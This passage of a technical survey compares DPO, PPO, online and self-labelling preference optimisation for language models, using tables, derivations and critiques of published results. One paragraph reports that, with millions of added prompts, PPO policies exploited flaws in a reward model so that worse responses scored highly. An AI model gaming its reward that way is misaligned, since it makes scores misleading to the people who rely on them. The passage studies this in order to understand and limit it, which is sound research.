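Ivison and colleagues compared the algorithms more broadly. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each, and tested the policies on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. PPO took its prompts from the same dataset as its reward model, so additional prompts cannot explain its results. The table gives the average scores:

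| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the data. Replacing Chatbot Arena with UltraFeedback raised both algorithms' scores by more than 6 points.

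The averages by type of benchmark depend heavily on individual datasets. PPO's average 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO reduced it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms had similar safety scores. Most of PPO's 1.3-point lead in reasoning comes from Nectar. In coding, PPO led on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, while DPO led in truthfulness by an average of 2.5 points.

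PPO policies were far more likely than DPO policies to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain some of the gains in reasoning. On Llama 3 8B, the paper's text describes DPO as the better algorithm, but the reported scores are 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size.

Many of the benchmark prompts are unlike those in the preference data, so the comparison partly tests the policies on new kinds of prompts. But there is no matching score on familiar prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether PPO generalised better or produced a slightly better policy overall.

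### The effect of fresh samples

PPO differs from DPO in its reward, its samples, its optimisation algorithm and sometimes its prompts, so these comparisons cannot show which difference is responsible for the results. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in algorithm by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Offline training used recorded responses. Online training sampled responses from the current policy and used a preference model to label them. The preference model had learned from the same human comparisons as the offline policy, so online training involved no additional human judgements.

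The comparison of online and offline versions used four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline results pooled many hyperparameter settings, while the online version used one fixed set, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the offline version's lower results.

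Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap between online and offline training: that the offline data cover too few responses, that their quality is too low, that offline policies are poor classifiers, that the contrastive loss is at fault, and that the policies are too small. None was convincing. The offline policies were more accurate than the online ones at picking the better of two responses, but they generated worse responses. The gap remained with a non-contrastive loss and with larger policies. Offline training did improve with data from a model close to the starting policy, which agrees with the safety experiments of Xu and colleagues. Tang and colleagues used IPO, so their results apply to DPO only by analogy, and they drew prompts from one fixed collection per dataset.

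### When both routes should lead to the same policy

Online training works better than DPO, which is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and its labels for fresh samples add no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that the two methods produce the same policy when the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions.

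The argument resembles the one for models that can represent any function. The best-fitting reward is the implicit reward of the policy that direct fitting would find, and reinforcement learning on that reward returns the same policy. The proof also covers models that cannot represent every function, as long as the two sets of functions match. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however few responses they cover. If training uses a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the trainable policy can represent the best solution among all policies.

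### A controlled comparison of summaries

Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these conditions in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. They used DPO with the same hyperparameters for both offline and online training.

For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest became a new preference pair. All the summaries came from the policy as it was at the start of the round. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 other Reddit posts, so this again tested general quality.

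Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, and its lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers varied the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as that policy.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Result |
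|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | A second epoch of offline DPO | The gap remained |
| Only online training stays close enough to the reference policy | The same KL regularisation for both | The gap remained |
| More samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Preference pairs written by one model only | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy |
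| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Accuracy on familiar pairs and choice of the best among $N$ summaries | The explicit reward was better at both |

In the test with pairs from a single model, the fine-tuned starting model wrote all the responses and GPT-4o labelled them. Online DPO from that starting model was only about as good as offline DPO. Like the results of Xu and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, this suggests that much of the benefit of a first online round comes from replacing another model's responses with the policy's own. It does not explain the further gain from a second round, which started from the offline DPO policy.

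The last row of the table shows that the explicit reward was already more accurate on familiar data. Its advantage on unfamiliar responses may follow from that, although it may also generalise better. Lin and colleagues found that the two rewards were almost equally accurate on familiar data, so the explicit reward's advantage there probably depends on the models or the dataset. The token-level account of Razin and colleagues offers one reason why two rewards from the same network can generalise differently.

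### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation that relies on verification (judging a response) being easier than generation (writing one). Checking a path through a maze requires knowing only whether it crosses a wall and reaches the exit, while finding the way from any point requires knowing the best direction at every point. If good summaries are likewise easier to recognise than to write, a network may learn a simple and accurate reward from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

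This would reconcile the proof with the experiments. The reward model and the policy may be able to represent the same functions, but training finds simple functions more easily, and a simple reward can have a complicated optimal policy. With unlimited data, the advantage should disappear.

One observation supports the premise that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. The hypothesis also predicts that online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways.

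First, they reduced the task to two-word summaries, which should be much easier to write. A round of online DPO now improved the offline DPO policy by at most about 1 percentage point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. Judging summaries by this score effectively requires the reference text, and a model that had the text could simply output it. Online DPO brought no improvement, while another epoch of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

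Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the preference data leave fewer responses uncovered. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, since it had no access to the reference texts for new posts. Razin and colleagues' experiments on Hamiltonian cycles also complicate the argument, because their DPO policy could recognise valid routes almost perfectly without being able to write them. A policy therefore does not always have to learn to generate before it can verify. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from one task and models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

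Open pipelines such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use both DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. This order is consistent with the finding that online training can improve a policy already trained with DPO. But the reward in the reinforcement learning stage comes from a program that checks answers, so the success of these pipelines is not evidence that a learned reward model generalises better than DPO.

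### Training DPO for a shift in advance

Other researchers keep DPO offline and change its loss so that the policy performs better on unfamiliar data. Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst loss over data distributions near the training distribution, whereas ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on the training pairs. Jian and Yang (2026) list several earlier variants in *TPO*. WDPO and KLDPO allow for changes in the preference data as a whole, rDPO corrects for wrong labels, and Dr.DPO reduces the influence of noisy pairs. A group-robust method gives more weight to the groups of data on which the policy does worst.

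TPO protects against three kinds of shift. For shifts between groups, it gives more weight to groups with a high loss. For shifts in the prompts, it adds a small disturbance to each prompt's numerical representation, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, and trains the policy on the disturbed version. For shifts in preferences, it assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be reversed.

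The last part has a simple formula. Let $m$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and reversing the label adds exactly $m$ to it. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho \max(m, 0)$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and ½, this loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If $\rho = 0.05$, the target value of $m$ is about 2.94, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95 percent. Ordinary DPO has no such target for a pair with one label.

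Jian and Yang tested TPO on preference pairs constructed from a dataset of emotional texts. They changed the mixture of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, altered the reward function behind the preferences, or did all three. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B in percent, both on average and for the group with the lowest accuracy:

| Change | DPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
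|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 87.0 | 77.8 | 85.1 |
| Group mixture | 81.8 | 84.6 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2 | 85.5 | 77.0 | 82.6 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 82.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 85.3 | 76.4 | 79.9 |

TPO improved average accuracy by 2 to 3 points under each shift and raised the worst group's accuracy by more. It also had the highest average accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B. The earlier variants, WDPO and Dr.DPO, were less dependable. WDPO did better than DPO under every shift on the Qwen model, but both had lower average accuracy than DPO in all five conditions on the Llama model.

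These tests measure how well small models rank pairs, and replacing words with synonyms is a much milder change than moving from Reddit posts to news articles. TPO also keeps the recorded response pairs fixed across the possible shifts it covers, so it doesn't directly protect against the DPO loss's failure to determine the probability of unseen responses.

Jian and Yang also compared TPO with DPO on six general benchmarks, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. TPO's clearest gain was on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4 with DPO and between 77.5 and 79.6 with TPO, depending on $\rho$. The two methods scored within about a point of each other on tests of expert knowledge. They did not compare TPO with PPO, or test the text that TPO models produce after a controlled change of domain.

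## What unlabelled prompts add when an explicit reward scores them

Rafailov and colleagues asked whether self-labelling could "similarly make effective use of unlabeled prompts". "Similarly" refers to PPO, in which the policy writes responses but does not label them. A separate reward model, trained on human comparisons and then frozen, scores them.

The question also assumes that PPO benefits from unlabelled prompts, which the 2023 summarisation experiment did not establish. PPO had a lower win rate than DPO there even though it used extra Reddit posts, and the experiment included no PPO run without those posts.

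### One PPO step on an unlabelled prompt

Ivison and colleagues describe their implementation in enough detail to follow a single step. The policy receives a batch of 64 prompts and writes one response to each. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns a single number, $R$. PPO needs a reward for every token, so the implementation adds $R$ at the last token and subtracts a KL penalty at each one:

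$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, R$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, a four-token response has log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the reward model gives it 0.8. The token rewards are then −0.01, 0.005, −0.025 and 0.78, which add up to 0.75. If the value function predicted 0.5 before the first token, the response turned out 0.25 better than expected. This difference is the first token's advantage, and because it is positive, the update makes that token more likely. PPO does the same for each later token, using only the rewards still to come. It also limits the size of the step by removing any gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20 percent.

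PPO can train on unlabelled prompts without a second response or a preference label, so any text that works as a prompt will do. However, with a 13-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, PPO took three days, while DPO took nine hours. Generating responses took up more than 95 percent of PPO's training time.

### Building preference pairs from the same scores

The same reward model can instead label responses to new prompts for further rounds of DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* did this in its online training, pairing the best and worst of 25 responses. A pair records which response scored higher but not by how much, whereas PPO uses the score itself.

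Taking the worst response is not always a good rule. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) divided the responses to each prompt into seven reward levels and built 21 datasets from them to see which pairings suited DPO. Taking the rejected response from about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean reward was critical. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 25 responses lies near that level on average, but the worst of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The method assumes a strong reward model, which may not exist for every task.

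Labelling by a learned judge slightly predates DPO. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) trained a preference predictor on labelled pairs of behaviour segments, used it to label further pairs, and trained a policy on the result. The predictor needed a smoothness penalty, without which its preference could change sharply between two almost identical segments. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), Lee, Lim and colleagues label single responses instead. They prove that a reward threshold can separate winning from losing responses with high probability, and use such a threshold to label a large pool of unpaired samples.

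### Why extra prompts contain no new human judgements

Let $\theta$ stand for what people actually prefer, $D$ for the human comparisons, and $D'$ for the labels or scores that a reward model trained on $D$ gives to new responses. Once $D$ is fixed, $D'$ depends only on the choice of prompts and on random sampling, neither of which reveals anything more about $\theta$. The data-processing inequality from information theory then gives

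$$I(\theta; D') \le I(\theta; D)$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Swamy and colleagues use this inequality to argue that sampling from the policy cannot create information about preferences. Nor can a million extra prompts.

The argument assumes that the reward model learns only from $D$ and starts from the same network as the policy. A larger reward model may have more knowledge from pretraining, and one trained on other comparisons also reflects those judgements. A reward computed by running code adds facts about which answers are correct. In any of these cases, an improvement may come from the better reward rather than the extra prompts.

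Extra prompts can extend the learned judgements to inputs on which the policy has had no training. DPO affects the policy's answer to a new prompt only indirectly, through shared parameters. With an explicit reward, the policy can answer the prompt and receive feedback on that answer.

A small calculation shows when this feedback is useful. Suppose the policy answers a prompt well with probability $q$, and the reward model picks the better of a good and a bad answer with probability $a$. If the policy writes two answers and the reward model chooses one, the chosen answer is good with probability

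$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)a = q + q(1-q)(2a-1)$$

The last term is the improvement over a single answer. With $a = 0.65$, it is 7.5 percentage points at $q = 0.5$ but only 1.4 points at $q = 0.95$. If $a = 0.5$, there is no improvement, and if $a$ is lower, training on the labels pushes the policy towards bad answers.

Extra unlabelled prompts should help if the reward model generalises to them and the policy's answers still vary in quality. They help most when they resemble the prompts users will send after deployment, since gains on other prompts must carry over through shared parameters. They should add little if the labelled prompts have already taught the policy to answer well, and they can hurt where the reward model is wrong more often than right.

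### Separating fresh responses from extra prompts

PPO usually differs from DPO by training on both newly sampled responses and extra prompts. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) separated the effects of these two differences by comparing DPO with reward-based training on the labelled prompts alone and on additional prompts.

Their analysis distinguishes three errors: $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from sampling finitely many prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from sampling finitely many responses to each prompt. Without a KL penalty, reward-based training on the labelled prompts falls short of the best policy by at most $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$. For a method limited to the recorded responses, the bound is $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$. Additional prompts reduce $\varepsilon_s$ but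 not $\varepsilon_r$.

These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that one method beats another. The method in the second bound also only roughly approximates DPO. It maximises a learned reward over the two recorded responses to each prompt, while DPO's derivation starts from an average over all the responses the policy could generate.

The experiments used synthetic problems with a known reward. In the simpler one, a prompt is a number between 0 and 1, there are four possible responses, and training uses 20 preference pairs. The policy has two parameters and uses either the same numerical features as the reward model or different ones. In the harder problem, a prompt is a list of 50 numbers, there are ten possible responses, and two small neural networks learn from 50 pairs. The table shows how far each policy's average reward fell below the optimum, so lower is better:

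| Problem | DPO | Reward, labelled prompts only | Reward, twice as many unlabelled prompts | Reward, ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Simple, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.197 | 0.186 |

Reward-based training beat DPO even without extra prompts. In the simple problem, the extra prompts removed only about 5 percent of the remaining shortfall, perhaps because 20 prompts already provide a lot of information about a policy with two parameters. With neural networks, the extra prompts removed about 40 percent, and the first 100 accounted for nearly all of that. In plots of the simple policies, DPO was close to the optimum near the labelled prompts and further from it elsewhere, where the reward-based policies tended to do better.

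The conditions favoured extra prompts. The extra prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the reward model did not have to score unfamiliar kinds of prompt. There were also at most ten possible responses, so Li and colleagues could compute the expected reward exactly, which is impossible for a language model.

### Mathematics prompts for Tülu 2

Ivison and colleagues tested whether extra prompts could improve the score of a language model, Tülu 2 13B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ran PPO on prompts from three sources: GSM8K's own training problems, mathematics questions mined from other datasets, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. Four reward models scored the responses. These had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs that included some mathematics.

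With GSM8K's training problems as prompts, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, and the best policy solved 62 percent of the test problems, up from 46 percent before PPO. Not all of this gain required mathematics prompts, since the larger UltraFeedback reward model brought the policy to 58 percent in a separate run with the full set of 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with either kind of mathematics prompt than with UltraFeedback prompts, as one would expect if it could not judge mathematics.

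The researchers then tried to improve the model in general. They combined UltraFeedback with 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts and drew 60,908 prompts from the result, so that only the mixture changed and not the amount. The table gives the GSM8K score and the average over all 11 benchmarks:

| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts |
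|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The average fell slightly with every reward model, and even the mathematics scores did not improve consistently. Using all the prompts instead of a sample did not help either. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already varied enough. That would not explain why Llama 3 8B's average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 with the mixed prompts and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper reports only that mixed prompts did not improve performance.

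### Adding prompts when there are already many

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, nearly tripling the prompts had a small effect. This result is easier to interpret because the optimiser was DPO throughout. Swamy and colleagues took the additional prompts from the 117,000-example fine-tuning dataset.

This result fits the calculation above. The new prompts were more Reddit posts, and the starting model had already learned from human-written summaries of those same posts, so the reward model's scores covered little that was new to the starting model. The experiment does not show what would happen with a new kind of text, such as news articles.

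At a much larger scale, the reward model limited performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts to an existing one million and trained ByteDance models with PPO. The extra prompts did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

The researchers' reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 was supposed to mean that the response was better. Responses to about 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model. This problem became more common and more severe as scores rose.

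Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder for the policy and less open to exploitation. They also began training with coding and mathematics, where test cases or known answers make the reward harder to exploit. Together, the two changes raised the overall score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points over PPO on the original million prompts. This suggests that a small, well-chosen part of the new prompts was more useful than all of them, although the figure combines the effects of prompt choice and training order.

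Selection still matters in more recent work. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon in eight stages. For the reinforcement learning stages before RLHF, they removed prompts that the policy already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the improvement disappears at $q = 1$ and $q = 0$. They put RLHF last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit. During that stage, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing.

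These gains are large, but the before-and-after figures measure the whole RLHF stage, so they do not show how much came from the prompts and how much from the reward.

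## Training on labels that the DPO policy produces itself

Self-labelling ranks responses with the DPO policy's own implicit reward instead of the frozen reward model. Further DPO training then uses these rankings as if labellers had supplied them.

### The loop, step by step

1. Train the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with DPO on the labelled preference pairs. The result is $\pi_0$.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the latest policy.
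3. Score each response with the implicit reward.
4. Form a new preference pair, with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
5. Run DPO on the new pairs, usually with the latest policy as the new reference policy.
6. Return to step 2 with the policy that results.

Published versions differ mainly in which two models the implicit reward compares in step 3. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, always compare the latest policy with the model from before any preference training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, compare the latest policy with the one from the previous round. Lin and colleagues compute the implicit reward from $\pi_0$ and keep it fixed in all later rounds. The three methods use 2, 16 and 8 responses per prompt, respectively.

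### What a self-made label does to the gradient

Suppose the policy generates two responses to a prompt, and let $M$ be the implicit reward of the first minus that of the second. If $M$ is positive, the first response is labelled as chosen. As long as the reference policy stays the same, the DPO loss for this pair is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, and training increases $M$ with weight $\sigma(-M)$. The update therefore strengthens a preference the policy already has, whether or not that preference is right.

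If $M = 2$ but a person prefers the second response, the human label pushes $M$ down with a weight of 0.88, whereas the self-made label would push it up with a weight of 0.12. Human labels have the most influence where the policy is confidently wrong, and self-made labels don't correct those errors.

The policy's own label provides a training signal only because step 4 rounds a probability to a hard label. If the new pair kept the policy's predicted preference, $p = \sigma(M)$, as a soft label, the derivative of the loss with respect to $M$ would be $\sigma(M) - p = 0$, and the pair would not change the policy. Rounding also gives the largest weight, close to 0.5, to pairs with $M$ near zero, whose labels are the least reliable.

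Resetting the reference policy in step 5 changes the weights, since every pair then starts at 0.5 however uncertain its label. To see what a whole round does, suppose that it reaches the exact RLHF optimum for the implicit reward, with $\pi_0$ as the new reference policy and the same $\beta$:

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_0(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

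This is the policy that the same reward would have produced with half the $\beta$. The round sharpens the policy without adding any information about preferences. If the reference policy gave two responses equal probability and the first DPO run moved them to 60 and 40 percent, this round raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.25, which moves them to about 69 and 31 percent. The more likely response gains probability even if it is the worse one.

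Real training only approximates this optimum, and because the parameters are shared, each update also affects other responses. This is one reason imperfect labels can still help. Unrelated errors push the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as a bias towards long answers, push in the same direction and add up.

Fresh samples offer some protection. DPO on recorded responses never directly lowers the probability of a bad response that is missing from the data. Chen and colleagues point out that once such a response becomes likely, the policy will probably sample it, and it can then become the rejected response. But this assumes the label is correct. Filtering can remove or weaken uncertain pairs, but only labels from outside the policy can reverse its high-confidence orderings.

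### New responses to labelled prompts

Chen and colleagues applied their method, DICE, to two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B-DPO. In each round, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward, after a penalty for length, formed a preference pair. The policy then trained for 300 steps on 9,600 pairs. To limit the damage from wrong labels, half of these pairs for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama came from the original data.

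The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for longer answers. Before the extra training, it was 12.7 percent for Zephyr and 18.2 percent for Llama. The table shows it afterwards:

| Further training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
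|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| The same, with a new reference policy each round | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the model as a prompted judge | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries with a different judge, DICE raised Zephyr's score from 10 to 18 percent and Llama's from 22 to 39. The new pairs also improved results with other losses. In the first round, Zephyr trained with IPO reached 18.5 percent on the new pairs, compared with 14.8 on the original ones. PPO gained much less from the implicit reward, with a length-controlled win rate of 13.3 percent, but Chen and colleagues used its recommended settings without tuning them.

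These gains are large, but they do not settle the question from 2023 of whether unlabelled prompts add anything, because DICE takes its prompts from the labelled pairs and uses the same ones in every round. DICE shows only that a DPO policy can benefit from labelling its own new responses.

UltraFeedback's original labels also come from a model, GPT-4, although both Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues call them human preferences. A GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2 as well, so these experiments measure how well a policy extends GPT-4's preferences.

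### New prompts from the same dataset

Spread Preference Annotation uses new prompts in each round. Kim and colleagues kept 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3.3 percent of the dataset, and trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them with DPO. They then used only the prompts from the remaining pairs, with 8,000 in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
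|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 7.6% | 4.7% | 901 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 9.0% | 7.7% | 1,802 |
| Self-labelling, one round | 2,000 | 11.9% | 13.0% | 2,150 |
| Self-labelling, two rounds | 2,000 | 16.2% | 19.9% | 2,749 |
| Self-labelling, three rounds | 2,000 | 15.4% | 21.1% | not reported |
| DPO on the whole dataset | about 60,000 | 11.8% | 10.0% | 1,552 |

The self-labelling policy beat the policy in the last row, which was trained on thirty times as many labels but only on recorded responses written by other models. The two policies therefore learned from different responses, so the result does not show that the self-labelling policy's labels are better than GPT-4's. A fair comparison would have had GPT-4 label the same fresh responses.

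The experiment also has no run in which the policy labels new responses to the original 2,000 prompts, so the effect of new prompts cannot be separated from that of fresh responses. Fresh responses alone may help, since DICE improved another model built on Mistral-7B using only old prompts. The labelled pairs still mattered. With the later prompts unchanged, increasing the labelled share from 0.8 to 10 percent of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate after two rounds from 10.4 to 18.5 percent.

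Stronger models gained less from self-labelling. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 25.0 percent, from 24.2 percent with DPO on the same 2,000 pairs, and that of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 to 28.8 percent, from 27.7 percent. Llama's raw win rate rose by more than 9 points, so much of its apparent improvement probably came from longer answers. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the Mistral model hardly improved in coding and got worse in mathematics.

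Kim and colleagues also tried to limit the effect of wrong labels. For the tenth of pairs with the lowest confidence, they softened the label, giving the loss for the stated order a weight of 0.9 and the loss for the reverse order a weight of 0.1. To avoid using the same predictions for making labels and checking them, they measured confidence with an imaginary policy that had moved further from the reference policy. They computed its token scores, or logits, as

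$$h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\, h_{\text{ref}}$$

with $\lambda$ falling from ½ to ⅛ over the three rounds. This approximates a policy trained with a KL penalty $1+\lambda$ times smaller, so it is another form of the sharpening described above and not an independent opinion. It raised the final length-controlled win rate from 14.4 to 15.4 percent. With three different samples of 2,000 labelled pairs, the two-round result ranged from 13.8 to 16.4 percent, so a difference of one point could easily be chance. The loop itself accounts for most of the gain.

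One variant needed no preference labels. It treated Mistral-7B-Instruct as the DPO policy and the base Mistral-7B as the reference policy, so the log-ratio measured what instruction tuning had changed. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1 to 11.6 percent.

### The policy's labels against an explicit reward model's

An experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closest to the comparison with PPO that the 2023 question implies. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and trained an explicit reward model on the same data. They then ran the loop twice on a separate set of prompts, once with each reward as the labeller. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in percent:

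| Source of the labels | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| DPO policy's implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

After two rounds, labels from the explicit reward raised the DPO policy's win rate by 3.8 points, while the policy's own labels raised it by 1.0 point. Sampling error on 805 test prompts is roughly one point for win rates of this size, so the smaller gain is barely distinguishable from zero. Both rewards stayed fixed, and the policies shared their starting point, prompts and training procedure, so the difference seems to come from the quality of the labels. This is consistent with the explicit reward's higher accuracy on unfamiliar chat data.

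The result is limited because Gemma-2B is a very small model and Lin and colleagues reported one run for each labeller. They also did not use DICE's length correction or update the implicit reward between rounds, and either change might have narrowed the gap.

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about label quality. They compared several labellers with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of responses from DICE's first round with Zephyr. The implicit reward's labels matched GPT-4o's on 69.8 percent of the pairs, against 62.4 percent for an explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same 60,000 comparisons, and 65.6 percent for an outside reward model trained on 555,000.

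The choice of pairs favours the implicit reward. DICE pairs the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward ranked highest and lowest out of 16, so the gap between them under that reward is unusually wide. An explicit model would have selected different pairs. The prompts were also familiar, whereas Lin and colleagues used new ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on the explicit model's labels.

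Kim and colleagues did train such a policy, with an explicit model called PairRM as the labeller. Starting from the policy after one round of self-labelling, they ran a second round with labels from several sources:

| Source of the labels in round 2 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy after round 1) | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| Implicit reward, relative to the original model | 15.1% | 19.6% |
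| Implicit reward, relative to the previous round's policy | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| PairRM | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| The policy's probabilities, without a reference policy | 12.8% | 12.4% |

They suggest that PairRM falls behind because it stays fixed while the policy's responses drift away from the data PairRM was trained on. But Lin and colleagues' explicit reward also stayed fixed and still gave the better policy. PairRM learned from about 500,000 comparisons from six sources, including all of UltraFeedback, and started from a different network, so its result cannot isolate the effect of using an explicit reward.

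### Length as an error that adds up

Uncorrected implicit rewards strongly favoured long answers. In DICE's first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, while UltraFeedback's original pairs were nearly balanced. DICE corrects this by subtracting $\alpha$ times the number of characters from the reward, using the $\alpha$ that brings the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses closest together. For Zephyr this was 0.023, which left the chosen responses 21 characters shorter on average. At that value, a response 100 characters longer than another needs an implicit reward 2.3 higher to tie with it.

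Ablations with Zephyr show how much this mattered in the first round:

| Share of original pairs | $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.4% | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.0% | 1,848 |
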